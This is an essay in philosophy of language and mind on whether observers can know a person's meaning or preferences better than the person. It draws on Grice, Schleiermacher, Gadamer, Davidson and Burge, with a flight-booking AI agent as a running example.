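# Whether an observer can know what a person means or values better than the person can say it

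## What a person says, means and values

People misreport their motives, forget to mention conditions that matter to them, and make choices they soon regret. So friends, doctors, literary critics and shop assistants sometimes claim to know what someone means or wants better than that person can say it. Philosophers of language and mind, psychologists, economists, and designers of machines that act on people's instructions have all asked whether such a claim can be true, and how anyone could show it to be true or false. The observer can be any person or machine that forms a view of what someone else means or values.

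Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to buy "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The assistant does so, but the ticket is nonrefundable and includes a thirty-hour layover, and the traveller is dismayed. Ellis and Huang (2026) use a version of this case in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, where the assistant is an AI agent and the layover is "extremely long", which the traveller may have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. Whether the assistant got the instruction wrong depends on what it had to get right, which might be the meaning of the words, what the traveller meant by them, what she wants from this trip, or what she values in general. An assistant can succeed at any one of these while failing at the others.

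### The words and the speaker

The assistant has a good defence on the words alone, because "cheapest" means lowest in price and no other ticket cost less. But the words don't specify which day or airports to consider, or whether to include the charge for a suitcase. Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, makes the same point about the sentence "It's late". Something is late only by some schedule, and speakers apply the schedule with very different strictness. A railway controller with a stopwatch may say "It's late" of a train due at 5:25 that stops at 5:26, when most passengers would call it punctual. The same sentence may also convey that it is time to go home. Sperber concludes that knowing the language gives a hearer only part of the meaning, and that the hearer works out the rest by making inferences about the speaker.

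The hearer is trying to infer speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to convey by an utterance, as distinct from what the words conventionally mean. In the classic account, *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice proposed that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognising that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates the parts of this definition with an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognise her intention.

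Requests work in much the same way, except that the speaker intends to produce an action rather than a belief. Grice imagines wanting to get rid of a greedy visitor. If he threw a pound note out of the window, the visitor would probably go after it, but Grice would not have meant anything by the throw, because it would work whether or not the visitor saw its purpose. If he pointed to the door instead, the visitor would have to recognise what Grice wanted, and the gesture would mean that the visitor should go. So the traveller meant whichever purchase she intended the assistant to make as a result of recognising her intention.

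She may never have thought about layovers, but Grice does not require that she did. He thinks speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly, and that when they haven't, hearers presume they intend what people normally convey by those words. When in doubt, hearers look to the context and to any obvious purpose the speaker has. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, does not want a bicycle pump. A traveller with ordinary business in Washington also has an obvious purpose, and thirty hours in a transit lounge fit it badly. The parallel is imperfect because the hearer at the fire chooses between two meanings of "pump", whereas no sense of "cheapest" includes a limit on waiting time, so the assistant would have to supply the limit itself.

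Grice's later notion of conversational implicature may help here. An implicature is something a hearer can work out from how a speaker puts a remark, although the words do not contain it. If a driver says that he is low on petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner, the reply conveys that the station is open, since otherwise it would be beside the point. The passer-by can add, without contradicting himself, that he does not know whether it is open, and this cancels the implicature. The traveller could likewise have added that she did not care how long the journey took, so the limit was never part of what her words mean. Whether it was part of what she meant depends on whether she was relying on the assistant to work it out.

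Some of what the traveller had in mind is not part of what she meant, on any reading. Grice counts only the primary intention behind an utterance as part of its meaning. If a speaker wants one effect to lead to a second, and the second does not depend on the hearer's recognising anything further, the speaker did not mean the second. So if the traveller is saving money for her sister's wedding, the assistant can understand her instruction perfectly without knowing that.

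Asking the traveller what she meant may not reveal what she meant when she spoke. Grice notes that in a few very difficult cases, such as when a philosopher is asked about an obscure passage in his own work, the answer is not based on memory and is "more like a decision" about how to take the words. When the traveller says "Of course I didn't mean *that*", she may be reporting an intention she had when she spoke, or she may be settling the point for the first time. Predicting her reply does not by itself show which she is doing.

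Philosophers also disagree about whether the speaker's intention fixes what an utterance means. Leth (2019), in *Utterance Interpretation and Actual Intentions*, describes a long dispute between intentionalists, who think that it does, within limits on what words can be used to mean, and their opponents, who look to the conventions and cues available to the hearer. Leth himself thinks that nothing fixes the meaning, and that hearers look for an interpretation that serves their purpose. A hearer who wants to hold the speaker responsible needs the most reasonable interpretation of the utterance, judged by public evidence. A hearer who only wants to follow the conversation looks for an interpretation that the speaker will accept. If the traveller demanded her money back from a human travel agent, they would argue about how a competent agent should have taken the instruction, and the agent could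 win that argument despite having misunderstood what she intended.

We can also know what she means without knowing what she wants or values. On this trip, she may want to arrive on Thursday, fit to speak at a meeting, and to spend as little as possible. Her values apply to many other occasions too, and might include thrift, sleep and not being a burden to her hosts. What she wants on one occasion can conflict with those values. If a thrifty woman wants to arrive quickly just this once, a friend who knows very well how thrifty she is would predict the wrong ticket.

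### Stated, revealed and underlying preference

Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want in an instruction, a survey answer or a description, such as "the cheapest flight". A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, assuming they choose what they prefer. If the traveller has paid extra three times to avoid an overnight stop, those bookings imply that she prefers shorter journeys, without her having to say so. She did not mean anything by the bookings in Grice's sense. They are closer to his example of a natural sign, the spots that mean measles, but they are much less reliable evidence.

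As Ellis and Huang point out, people can in principle make a statement as precise as they like, but may struggle to do so; choices require no description, but a limited number of them typically fits many different preferences. For example, someone might make three expensive bookings because they dislike airports, fear missed connections, or have an employer who is paying.

A person's underlying preference is the one that her statements and choices are supposed to be imperfect evidence of. The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers one possible account of what it is. He takes preferences in economics to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", or judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects his view and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of this kind. On Hausman's view, the traveller's underlying preference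 between two itineraries would be her ranking of them after counting the fare, the hours and the lost sleep. It is disputed whether people generally have such rankings before anyone asks them.

A more radical position holds that choices are not evidence of anything behind them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping all reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists have largely not followed him, and a psychological reading now seems to prevail. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourism, on which preferences merely redescribe behaviour, from mentalism, which they defend and on which preferences are real but not directly observable, like electrons. If a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, an observer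 with the traveller's complete booking history may well know her preferences better than she does. But if it is a state of her mind, the history and her own account are both evidence of it, and either may mislead.

Her account does, however, have a special standing. First-person authority is the presumption that a person's sincere word about their own present thoughts and meanings is correct. In his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson describes it as a presumption that a speaker is not mistaken when he says that he has a belief, hope, desire or intention. The presumption does not cover what he says about other people's beliefs and desires. Davidson accepts that a person can be wrong about his own attitudes and that other people's evidence can overturn his judgment. Nor does the authority extend to the facts a belief is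 about. If somebody claims to have noticed that the house is on fire, he has authority about whether he believes it, but not about whether the house is burning. The traveller likewise has authority about what she now wants, but not about which ticket is cheapest. Her forecast of how she will feel in the twentieth hour of a layover is a prediction, and it can be wrong like any other.

Philosophers disagree about the source of this authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two ideas. One is that people are in a specially good position to know their own minds. The other is that conversation has a rule, under which anyone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such talk works. A rule of conversation could oblige the assistant to take the traveller at her word even when the assistant knew better.

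### Three ways to know better

"I know what you want better than you do" can express three different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest claim is that the observer is more accurate about a fact that the person gets wrong. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel relates that his wife mentions that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He makes an honest effort to find out whether he is angry, and denies it. He then concedes that he is wrong, as he says he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Her claim would be false if he were not angry and she had mistaken tiredness or concentration for anger. Neither his denial nor his agreement settles whether she is right, because he could be mistaken in either. The encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge describes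 a woman, Kate, who trusts her mother but comes to believe that she distrusts her because her therapist mistakenly tells her so.

A more modest observer claims only to have better words for what the person already knows. Schwitzgebel contrasts emotion with the case of a man who knows perfectly well what shade of tangerine his Volvo is but can't describe it. In a paint shop, this man might reject one sample after another until the assistant says "a dull orange, with some brown in it" and he replies "Yes, that's it". The assistant knew nothing about the car that the owner did not. The claim to have better words would be false if the description picked out samples that the owner rejects when he sees them. It would also be false if he had no definite shade in mind and merely took up the suggestion, because the assistant would then have given him an opinion instead of expressing one he had. The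 samples he rejected earlier are evidence of what he knew before anyone offered him the words.

An observer may also see consequences of a person's commitments that the person has not noticed. A member of a tennis club proposes that nobody should chair the committee for more than four years. A colleague points out that the rule would remove the present chairwoman, whom the proposer hopes to re-elect. The colleague would be wrong if the consequence did not follow, for example because the chairwoman has served only three years, or if the proposer had only ever meant four years in a row. Suppose the consequence does follow, and the proposer withdraws her rule when she hears of it. The colleague was right about what the rule implied, but he would be wrong to say that she "really wanted" the chairwoman gone, because people are free to give up a commitment when they see where it leads.

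The claim that the observer is more accurate is the only one of these that directly contradicts what the person sincerely says about their own mind. The car owner and the club member can be entirely right about what they think and still have something to learn from the observer.

The traveller's dismay by itself fits all three. She may have told the assistant that she did not mind long waits, and been wrong about herself. She may have known just what sort of journey she could stand but been unable to list its features. Or she may not have worked out that the lowest fare on that route would bring a thirty-hour wait. A fourth possibility is that nobody knew better than she did. She may have been content with any layover when she gave the instruction, and changed her mind in the tenth hour.

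These distinctions matter in practice for a machine that must learn what people value from what they say and do. Ellis and Huang treat the flight as a new form of the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for the trouble that can arise when one party acts on behalf of another. Usually the worry is that the agent has aims of its own, but here the agent may have none and still go wrong, because the person it acts for cannot fully say what they want. The statements and choices the machine learns from contain omissions and mistakes. If it takes every statement literally, it will buy the thirty-hour layover. If it corrects people, it needs some basis for deciding which statements and choices are mistakes and which express what the person values. Sooner or later it will correct somebody who made no mistake, such as a student with a free week and very little money who asked for the cheapest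 flight and meant exactly that. The student gave the same instruction as the dismayed traveller, so if neither has booked a flight before, the machine must rely on what it knows about travellers in general or ask before it buys.

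## Understanding an author better than the author did

Readers have long claimed to understand a book better than the person who wrote it. The best-known early statement of this claim is the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1781 remark about Plato. A generation later, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher turned much the same remark into a goal for all interpretation, of conversation as well as books. The two men meant different things by "better", and only one of their claims stands up well to later objections.

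### Kant on Plato

In *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant borrows the word "idea" from Plato to name concepts that nothing in experience could ever fully match. He says he will not investigate what Plato meant by it, but remarks that it is not unusual to find that "we understand an author better than he has understood himself". This can happen in conversation as well as with books, when we compare the thoughts that someone has expressed. An author who has not defined his concept precisely enough sometimes says, or even thinks, things that go against his own intention.

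Suppose an author writes that a good teacher never tells pupils the answer, and three chapters later praises a teacher who told a frightened child the answer. A reader who compares the two passages might suggest that the author's real concern is that teachers shouldn't do their pupils' thinking for them. The reader has noticed a conflict between the author's commitments and found a more exact concept that would remove it. Both are ways of knowing the author's view better than he did, but neither shows that he had the more exact concept in mind. He could also remove the conflict by keeping the strict rule and withdrawing his praise, and we can't tell from the two passages which he would prefer.

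Kant's subsequent discussion of Plato is more like philosophy than interpretation. People had mocked Plato's *Republic* as an idle dream of perfection, but Kant recommends following its thought further and, where Plato gives no help, clarifying it through our own efforts. He then proposes a constitution that gives each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's. This would have surprised Plato, since the *Republic* puts philosophers in charge and blames too much freedom for democracy's collapse into tyranny. Elsewhere Kant openly disagrees with Plato and refuses to extend ideas to mathematics as Plato did. Kant's proposals might all improve on Plato's theory without accurately describing what Plato meant.

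### Schleiermacher's procedure

Schleiermacher lectured on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, between 1805 and 1833. He repeatedly described its goal as to "understand the utterance at first just as well and then better than its author" (quoted in Zimmermann 2023, *»zuerst eben so gut und dann besser zu verstehen«*). Zimmermann argues that this formula takes up Kant's remark but decisively reinterprets it. Schleiermacher's interpreter must first recover what the author said, and needs a procedure for doing so.

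Schleiermacher's procedure assumes that misunderstanding is what normally happens and that interpreters have to work for understanding at every point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Daniel Ernst Schleiermacher* (2002). He wanted them to count nothing as understood until they could see why the author had to say it and could reconstruct it for themselves, whereas most people assume they understand a text until they come to something that makes no sense. His *Hermeneutics and Criticism*, published in 1838, four years after his death, describes understanding as speaking in reverse, since the speaker goes from a thought to words and the hearer has to get from the words back to the thought. Every utterance belongs both to a language and to one person's thinking, so the hearer has to interpret it in both ways.

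In grammatical interpretation, the reader infers the rule for using a word from its actual uses. Homer, for example, applies the colour word *chlôros* to healthy foliage, and a reader who had seen only those passages would translate it as "green", but he also applies it to honey. Schleiermacher's first rule is to settle any doubt about an expression from the language that the author shared with his original audience, and his second is to settle it from the surrounding words. According to *Schleiermacher's Hermeneutics*, a typescript study of his surviving notes, he thought interpreters should treat a dictionary only as a list of uses, set the most opposed uses next to each other, and look for the single meaning that connects them. "Green or yellow" would cover both the leaves and the honey, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Homer had neither of those concepts and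 did not use *chlôros* to mean "either green or yellow".

Psychological interpretation is about the particular author, and interpreters need it because the language often leaves open what the author meant. An author may have used a word only a few times, or used one that is ambiguous in its context. Even someone who knows what the words mean may not know what the speaker is doing with them. If a stranger beside a frozen lake says "The ice is thin over there", he could be making an observation, a threat or a joke. The interpreter has to form a hypothesis about him. Schleiermacher calls this "divination", which the encyclopedia relates to the French *deviner*, to guess. The guess goes beyond the evidence and can be wrong.

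With a book, the interpreter tries to guess what moved the author to write it, and to learn his style, which includes how he sees the subject as well as how he uses words. Schleiermacher later narrowed this to a search for one original decision from which the whole work develops. The encyclopedia doubts that many works are written this way. It also criticises him for normally accepting, as evidence of authors' psychology, only what they said or wrote. The Marquis de Sade's recorded acts of cruelty, for instance, seem as relevant to interpreting his books as his cruel statements do.

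Interpreters also need to understand the whole book to interpret a chapter properly, but they can understand the book only by reading its chapters. Schleiermacher's solution is to read quickly through to the end for a rough view of the whole, then use that view to correct their reading of the parts, which in turn improves their view of the whole. This avoids a vicious circle because understanding comes in degrees, and a rough reading is enough to begin with. For example, a reader may trust a novel's narrator until the last chapter, learn there that he has been lying, and then find that the first chapter means something quite different.

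The interpreter can stop when work on the grammatical side no longer forces any fundamental change on the psychological side, and vice versa. This is a weak test of whether the reading is true. A reader who mistakes a sincere pamphlet for satire may find irony in every sentence and take it as confirmation that the pamphlet is satire. Schleiermacher seems to have been aware of this problem. *Schleiermacher's Hermeneutics* reports that he thought an interpreter who had found the unified meaning of a word would have no guarantee of being right except a feeling. He also thought that the work never ends, since nobody knows the whole of a language or the whole of another person.

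Once an interpreter understands an utterance as well as its author did, he can understand it better by becoming conscious of things that shaped it without the author noticing. An author writing for his contemporaries simply uses their shared language, whereas a reader two centuries later has to study it, and may end up able to describe it in a way the author never could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Schleiermacher probably meant little more than this by "better", because he was generally sceptical about unconscious thought. His friend, the critic Friedrich Schlegel, made the much bolder claim that an excellent work "aims at more than it knows", and that its meaning has an infinite depth largely unknown to its author.

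### A rule that speakers follow but cannot state

A person's native language illustrates the modest version of the claim. Suppose the organiser of a soup kitchen asks a new colleague, "Who do you want to help?" She might be asking which hungry people he wants to serve, or which volunteers he wants to work with. If she had said "Who do you wanna help?", most English speakers would hear only the first meaning. They also say "Who do you wanna see?" but not "Who do you wanna win?" Very few of them could explain why. If asked, the organiser might well say that "wanna" is a casual way of saying "want to" and can replace it anywhere.

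A linguist can give a better account. In "Who do you want to win?", "who" stands for the person who would do the winning. In an ordinary statement, that person comes between "want" and "to", as in "I want Maria to win". The linguist's rule is that the two words don't contract when a question leaves a gap between them. The rule also covers sentences the organiser has never heard. According to the rule, she should reject "Who do you wanna drive the van?" but accept "Who do you wanna drive home?". If she is like most speakers, she will do so, whereas her own account of what she does gets the van sentence wrong.

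The linguist's main advantage over the speaker is that he can describe what she already knows how to do. He is also more accurate in one respect, because she has misdescribed her own usage. But her mistake is about a general pattern in her speech, and first-person authority does not extend to theories of grammar.

The linguist also shouldn't be too confident that he has found the rule she follows. Another linguist might say that "wanna" is possible only when the person who wants is also the one who would act, and this rule fits all the sentences above equally well. Both linguists can describe her usage better than she can, but before either could claim to have the right description, they would need further sentences for which their rules give different results.

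We can't work out from either rule what the organiser was asking when she said "Who do you want to help?" The linguist can explain why the sentence has two readings, but to choose between them he needs the same sort of evidence as anyone else, such as the list of volunteers in her hand. That choice is a matter of psychological interpretation, and a colleague who knows her well may be better at it. If the linguist guesses correctly, he knows what she meant as well as she does, but nothing in the example suggests that he knows it better. The example also shows that an interpreter can satisfy one half of Schleiermacher's formula without the other, since the linguist may understand her grammar better than she does but not understand her question as well as she does.

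Schlegel's claim needs more support than this. A critic might notice that bad news arrives during a meal in all of a novelist's books, a pattern the novelist herself has never noticed. He may be right about the pattern, but he makes a different claim if he adds that the books mean nobody is safe at home. On Grice's account of speaker meaning, the novelist would have had to intend her readers to recognise a thought like this. The meals could just as well be a sign of an unhappy childhood, or a habit she picked up from a writer she admires.

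### Understanding differently, or understanding something else

In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that later readers understand a work differently, not better. Makkreel (1997), in *Gadamer and the Problem of How to Relate Kant and Hegel*, explains that Gadamer rejected the goal of reconstructing the author's meaning, which he associated with Schleiermacher. Gadamer's model is the performance of a play. The play passes from author to performers to audiences, and nobody judges the result by comparing it with an authentic original. The play's meaning is public and grows over time. People who have lived under a dictator may notice things in *Antigone* that Sophocles did not, and there seems to be little to gain from ranking their understanding against his.

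But the linguist's account of "wanna" is better than the organiser's, not just different from it, because his is right about the van and hers is wrong. Gadamer could reply that he was discussing what we can learn from a work, and that a rule about contractions is only knowledge of the language the work is written in. That seems fair, but it doesn't count against the modest reading of Schleiermacher's formula. Corliss (1993), in *Schleiermacher's Hermeneutic and Its Critics*, argues that Schleiermacher has so many critics largely because *Truth and Method* is popular, and believes that they have not understood him very well. Critics commonly charge that by "divination" he meant projecting oneself into the text. According to the encyclopedia, this is basically mistaken, although he did think that interpreters need to have something in common with the people they interpret.

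Gadamer's view counts against anyone who claims better access to an author's intention, but it has a serious problem. If all readings are merely different, it is unclear how any of them could be wrong. Makkreel accepts that meaning can develop through a tradition, but he wants limits that exclude totally anachronistic readings. Someone who thinks Homer is describing green honey has understood him differently, but has also made a mistake. The new colleague has also made a mistake if the organiser was asking about volunteers and he tells her about the homeless families he hopes to feed.

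The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch objected to Kant for nearly the opposite reason, because he wanted the author's meaning to remain a fixed standard. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) he held that a reader in Kant's position knows the subject matter better than Plato did, but not Plato's meaning. For example, a physics teacher understands falling better than a pupil who writes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones. The pupil still meant what he wrote, and the teacher would misread his essay by reading the correct theory into it. Hirsch distinguishes an author's meaning from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a reader's own situation or a later theory. Much of what grows over time in Gadamer's account would count as significance in Hirsch's.

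Hirsch's objection fits Kant well. Kant said he would not investigate what Plato meant, and he read the Bible in a similar way. According to Makkreel, he preferred interpretations that brought out its moral spirit to historical scholarship about its authority, though he didn't reject the scholarship. The objection is weaker when an author contradicts himself. A reader who finds two claims in Plato that can't both be true has learnt something about Plato's thought, not only about ideas. But the contradiction doesn't show which claim Plato would have given up, and the reader can't ask him.

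Hirsch's objection does not apply to the linguist, who may know nothing about soup kitchens. He has no better grasp of the organiser's subject matter, and he is not relating her question to some concern of his own. He does know how her sentence comes to have the meanings it can have, which she could not have told us. This is the kind of better understanding that Schleiermacher's formula describes on its modest reading.

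People have used the formula for several purposes, which the philosopher Otto Friedrich Bollnow distinguished in a 1940 essay. The distinctions matter because the linguist's success can seem to support very different claims. The linguist has shown that an observer can state what a speaker does without noticing, but not that Kant could tell what Plato was trying to say, or that the critic has found a meaning in the novels that the novelist missed. Even with the organiser's question, his training only lets him put the two readings to her separately, so that she can tell him she was asking about the volunteers.

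## Why people are usually taken at their word about what they mean

When someone says what she means, others normally presume that she is right. This presumption is called first-person authority, and anyone who claims to know her meaning better than she does has to overcome it. Suppose the organiser of a soup kitchen tells her new colleague that she is asking about the volunteers. He will normally accept this, and he would need very unusual evidence to reply, "No, you mean the families." He would trust her much less if she told him what the treasurer was thinking, even if she had watched the treasurer closely all evening. How hard the presumption is to overcome depends on where the authority comes from.

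Davidson considers several explanations in his 1984 essay "First Person Authority" and finds that none of them works. Saying that people know their own minds by looking inward doesn't explain why they see better there than when they look at someone else. Ludwig Wittgenstein noticed that we judge other people's states of mind by what they say and do, but normally ascribe states of mind to ourselves without evidence. Davidson agrees, but this makes the authority more puzzling, since claims made without evidence aren't generally more reliable than claims made with it. A. J. Ayer compared the speaker to an eyewitness. But we discount an eyewitness who is short-sighted or prejudiced, while Davidson thinks a person never loses her special claim to be right about her own attitudes, even after someone has shown her to be wrong. That may be too strong. Schwitzgebel says he is usually wrong when he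 denies being angry about the dishes, and his wife could reasonably stop presuming that he is right.

Perhaps the authority doesn't rest on any advantage. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) describes a view, which the philosopher Crispin Wright finds in Wittgenstein, that giving priority to the thinker's own opinion is a basic principle of ascribing states of mind. This can seem the only option left if we deny that people know their own minds by inner perception or inference, though the philosopher Christopher Peacocke argues that there are others. Davidson thinks such principles leave room for scepticism. If we call other people "angry" on the basis of evidence but ourselves "angry" without any, a sceptic can ask whether the word means the same thing in both cases. If it didn't, Schwitzgebel and his wife would not be contradicting each other about the dishes, and neither could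 be said to know better.

### The speaker's own use of her words

Davidson's own explanation starts from the sentence "Wagner died happy" and the two people who have to understand it. The argument goes roughly as follows, with some additions from his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind".

1. A speaker sincerely says "Wagner died happy", and both she and her hearer know that she holds the sentence true.
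2. Anyone who knows this, and also knows what she means by the sentence, knows what she believes.
3. The hearer has to work out what she means from clues, such as her other remarks and what is going on around them, and he may get it badly wrong.
4. In the most basic cases, her words mean what they do because of the objects and events that regularly cause her to apply them. (This is the contestable step.)
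5. She therefore can't be applying her words to the wrong things most of the time, because whatever she regularly applies them to is what they mean.
6. So we must presume that she knows what she means, but we need not presume that the hearer does.
7. So we must also presume that she knows what she believes when she says it.

To support this, Davidson imagines two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate with nobody else around. Suppose one of them says "gavo" whenever a goat walks past, and the other guesses that it means "goat". Then she says it of a sheep right in front of her, and goes on saying it of sheep. He could decide that she keeps mistaking sheep for goats, but it would be more sensible to conclude that "gavo" covers both, since there is no dictionary or other speaker to make her wrong. She can still make a mistake on a particular occasion, for example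 by calling a large dog "gavo" in fog, but he can recognise the mistake only because he already knows what she usually means.

If this is right, an observer can't discover that somebody is wrong about what most of her words mean. If he thinks he has, he has misunderstood her. The argument is much weaker for any single remark, because it only rules out widespread error.

On this view, the speaker's knowledge is also rather limited. According to Davidson, she can't explain what her sentence means any better than by saying something like "'Wagner died happy' is true if and only if Wagner died happy". A child may call only dogs "dog" for months before she can tell anyone what a dog is, and one might object that using a word correctly is not the same as knowing what it means. Davidson could reply that correct use is all the child needs to express a belief about a dog and to know that she has it.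 But there is still plenty that an observer can know better than the speaker, as the linguist did when he explained "wanna" to the organiser.

A speaker's authority over what she means does not depend on her using words as the dictionary does. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson gives the example of someone who says "Lead the way and we'll precede". The hearer sees that the standard meaning would be absurd, notices that "precede" sounds like "proceed", and understands what the speaker intends. Still, people can't mean whatever they like by a word. Humpty Dumpty claimed they could when he used "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson approves of Keith Donnellan's reply that you can't intend to do something by a certain means unless you think it might work. So a speaker can't intend "glory" to mean a knockdown argument unless she thinks her audience could take it that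 way.

Davidson concedes that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues she has given her hearer, and that she can be wrong about what those clues were. This gives an observer some standing to say what she means. The traveller might think she had made it obvious that she was in a hurry, when she had only thought about it.

We can also decline to act on someone's account of what she means without claiming to know better. Leth describes a Russian woman at Minsk airport who joked in 2016 that there was TNT in her bag. The staff detained her and searched the bag. They did not need to believe she was serious, because the possibility was bad enough to act on.

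### Elms, beeches and arthritis

The argument from interpretation relies on the speaker's own use to fix what her words mean, but her use doesn't always do this. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Even so, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. His own use of the word can't explain this, because he might have applied it to beeches as often as to elms.

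Putnam argued that speakers divide up the work of using a language. Many people who wear gold rings can't tell gold from a good imitation. They rely on experts who can, and their word "gold" applies to the metal those experts would pick out. On this account, a forester knows better than Putnam which trees Putnam's word "elm" applies to.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that other people's usage affects what we believe as well as what our words apply to. He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and correctly believes that it is more painful in his wrists than in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. But the patient also tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and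 asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge then asks us to imagine the same man in a different community, with the same body, pains and history of hearing and saying the word "arthritis". The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries there also use the word for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that this man does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh. Nobody around him uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He believes something else, which may well be true. So the man would have had different beliefs if his neighbours had used a word differently, although nothing inside him, described physically, would have changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls the general view anti-individualism, the thesis that most representational mental states depend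 for their natures on things outside the individual.

The doctor knows better than her patient whether his belief can be true, and it may seem that she also knows better what the belief is. Davidson quotes the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, who suggests that when a thought depends on something outside the thinker, a third person might "be better placed to know which thought it was". If so, people would lack authority even about the thoughts they are having now.

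Davidson agrees that causes outside a person help to fix what she means and thinks, but he doesn't accept that her community's definitions do so in the way Burge describes. He says that until recently he believed arthritis always came from calcium deposits, and did not know that gout counted as arthritis. Suppose he and his better-informed friend Arthur both say "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's view, they express the same belief. But someone reporting Davidson's belief to a distant doctor trying to make a diagnosis would probably add that Davidson thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits. Davidson thinks the need for this addition shows that the simple report was not quite right. He admits that Burge could answer that a report can be literally correct and still mislead.

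The patient's reaction gives Burge some support. He gave up the claim, as we would expect if he had been trying to talk about the same disease as his doctor all along. Otherwise, he could have replied, "That's what I call arthritis, and I've got it in my thigh." But if he had spent the morning rubbing arthritis cream into his thigh, someone who knew only the medical definition would have been baffled. His wife, who knew he thought arthritis could occur anywhere in the body, could have predicted it. The doctor knows more than he does about what "arthritis" applies to, but that doesn't give her a better understanding of how he thought of his illness.

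### Knowing which thought one is thinking

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* explains why Burge's view seems to threaten self-knowledge. If our surroundings help determine what we think, and we can't find out about our surroundings just by reflecting, it seems we can't find out what we think just by reflecting either. Burge published an influential reply in 1988.

Burge's reply adapts an idea from Descartes. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quotes his example, the judgement "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Nobody can make this judgement without thinking that writing requires concentration, so making it makes it true. In the same way, the patient can judge that he is thinking that his arthritis has spread. He uses the same notion of arthritis to have the thought and to say which thought it is, whatever gives that notion its content. If he had grown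 up in the other community, he would have used a different notion for both. So he can't have picked out the wrong thought, even though he doesn't know that arthritis affects only joints.

Davidson also thinks that people can know their thoughts without knowing everything that makes those thoughts what they are. He compares thoughts to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A dermatologist who knew nothing of the patient's history could not tell sunburn from an identical burn with another cause. According to Davidson, people worry that we are in the dermatologist's position with our own thoughts because they imagine a thought as an object that the mind inspects. The organiser does not have to inspect anything to know that she is thinking about volunteers.

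Burge's reply is convincing for the thoughts it covers, but it doesn't cover many. Suppose someone secretly moves a woman to a planet where the lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. If she stays long enough, her word "water" will come to mean the local liquid, although she notices no change. She can still judge correctly that she is thinking that water is wet. But she may not be able to tell which liquid she was thinking about a year ago, before the move. Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that, given Burge's own account of what fixes the content of thoughts, slow switches like this can undermine self-knowledge.

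The philosopher Paul Boghossian pointed out further limits, which *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* summarises. Judging that you are afraid does not make you afraid, and judging that you have a long-standing belief or desire does not give you one. When the traveller gives her instruction, she can't be wrong that she is thinking about the cheapest flight, but she could be wrong that she wants it. Burge's argument therefore does little to support a person's claim to authority about what she wants or values.

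According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge also holds that introspective judgements must be immune to brute errors if they are to play their part in critical reasoning. A brute error is one that a person makes through no fault of her own, as when she mistakes a very good wax pear for fruit. On this view, an observer who contradicts someone about her own mind implies that she has been careless or irrational, or that something in her is not working properly. This is plausible for a thought she has just expressed, but less so for Schwitzgebel's anger, since he made an honest effort to find out whether he was angry and seems to have been rational.

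### Expressing, deciding and finding out

Four newer accounts of how people can speak for their own minds apply more readily to feelings and desires. They differ a good deal on how often an observer could be right.

In *Speaking My Mind* (2004), the philosopher Dorit Bar-On discusses avowals, the spontaneous statements people make about their present states of mind. A woman who runs up to an old friend and says "I'm so glad to see you" is expressing her gladness much as she would by hugging him. She hasn't examined herself and found that she is glad, so asking how she knows would be as odd as asking for the evidence behind a hug. Bar-On holds that an avowal also says something true or false about the speaker, which the simplest version of this idea denies. Schwitzgebel's "I'm not angry", for example, clearly contradicts what his wife says, so one of them must be wrong.

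This explains why challenging an avowal is usually out of place. Avowals can still be wrong, as when a nervous patient cries "That hurts!" before the dentist's drill has touched the tooth. The account works much better for outbursts than for considered answers. When the traveller fills in a form about how much she minds long layovers, she may have no feeling about them to express at that moment.

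Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) puts more weight on decisions. If someone asks the organiser whether she thinks the van will last another winter, she considers the rust and the mileage, not her own psychology. Once she has made up her mind, she can say what she believes. Moran thinks people have authority about their attitudes because they can answer questions about them this way, by settling what to think or do. A colleague who could predict her answer perfectly still could not make up her mind for her.

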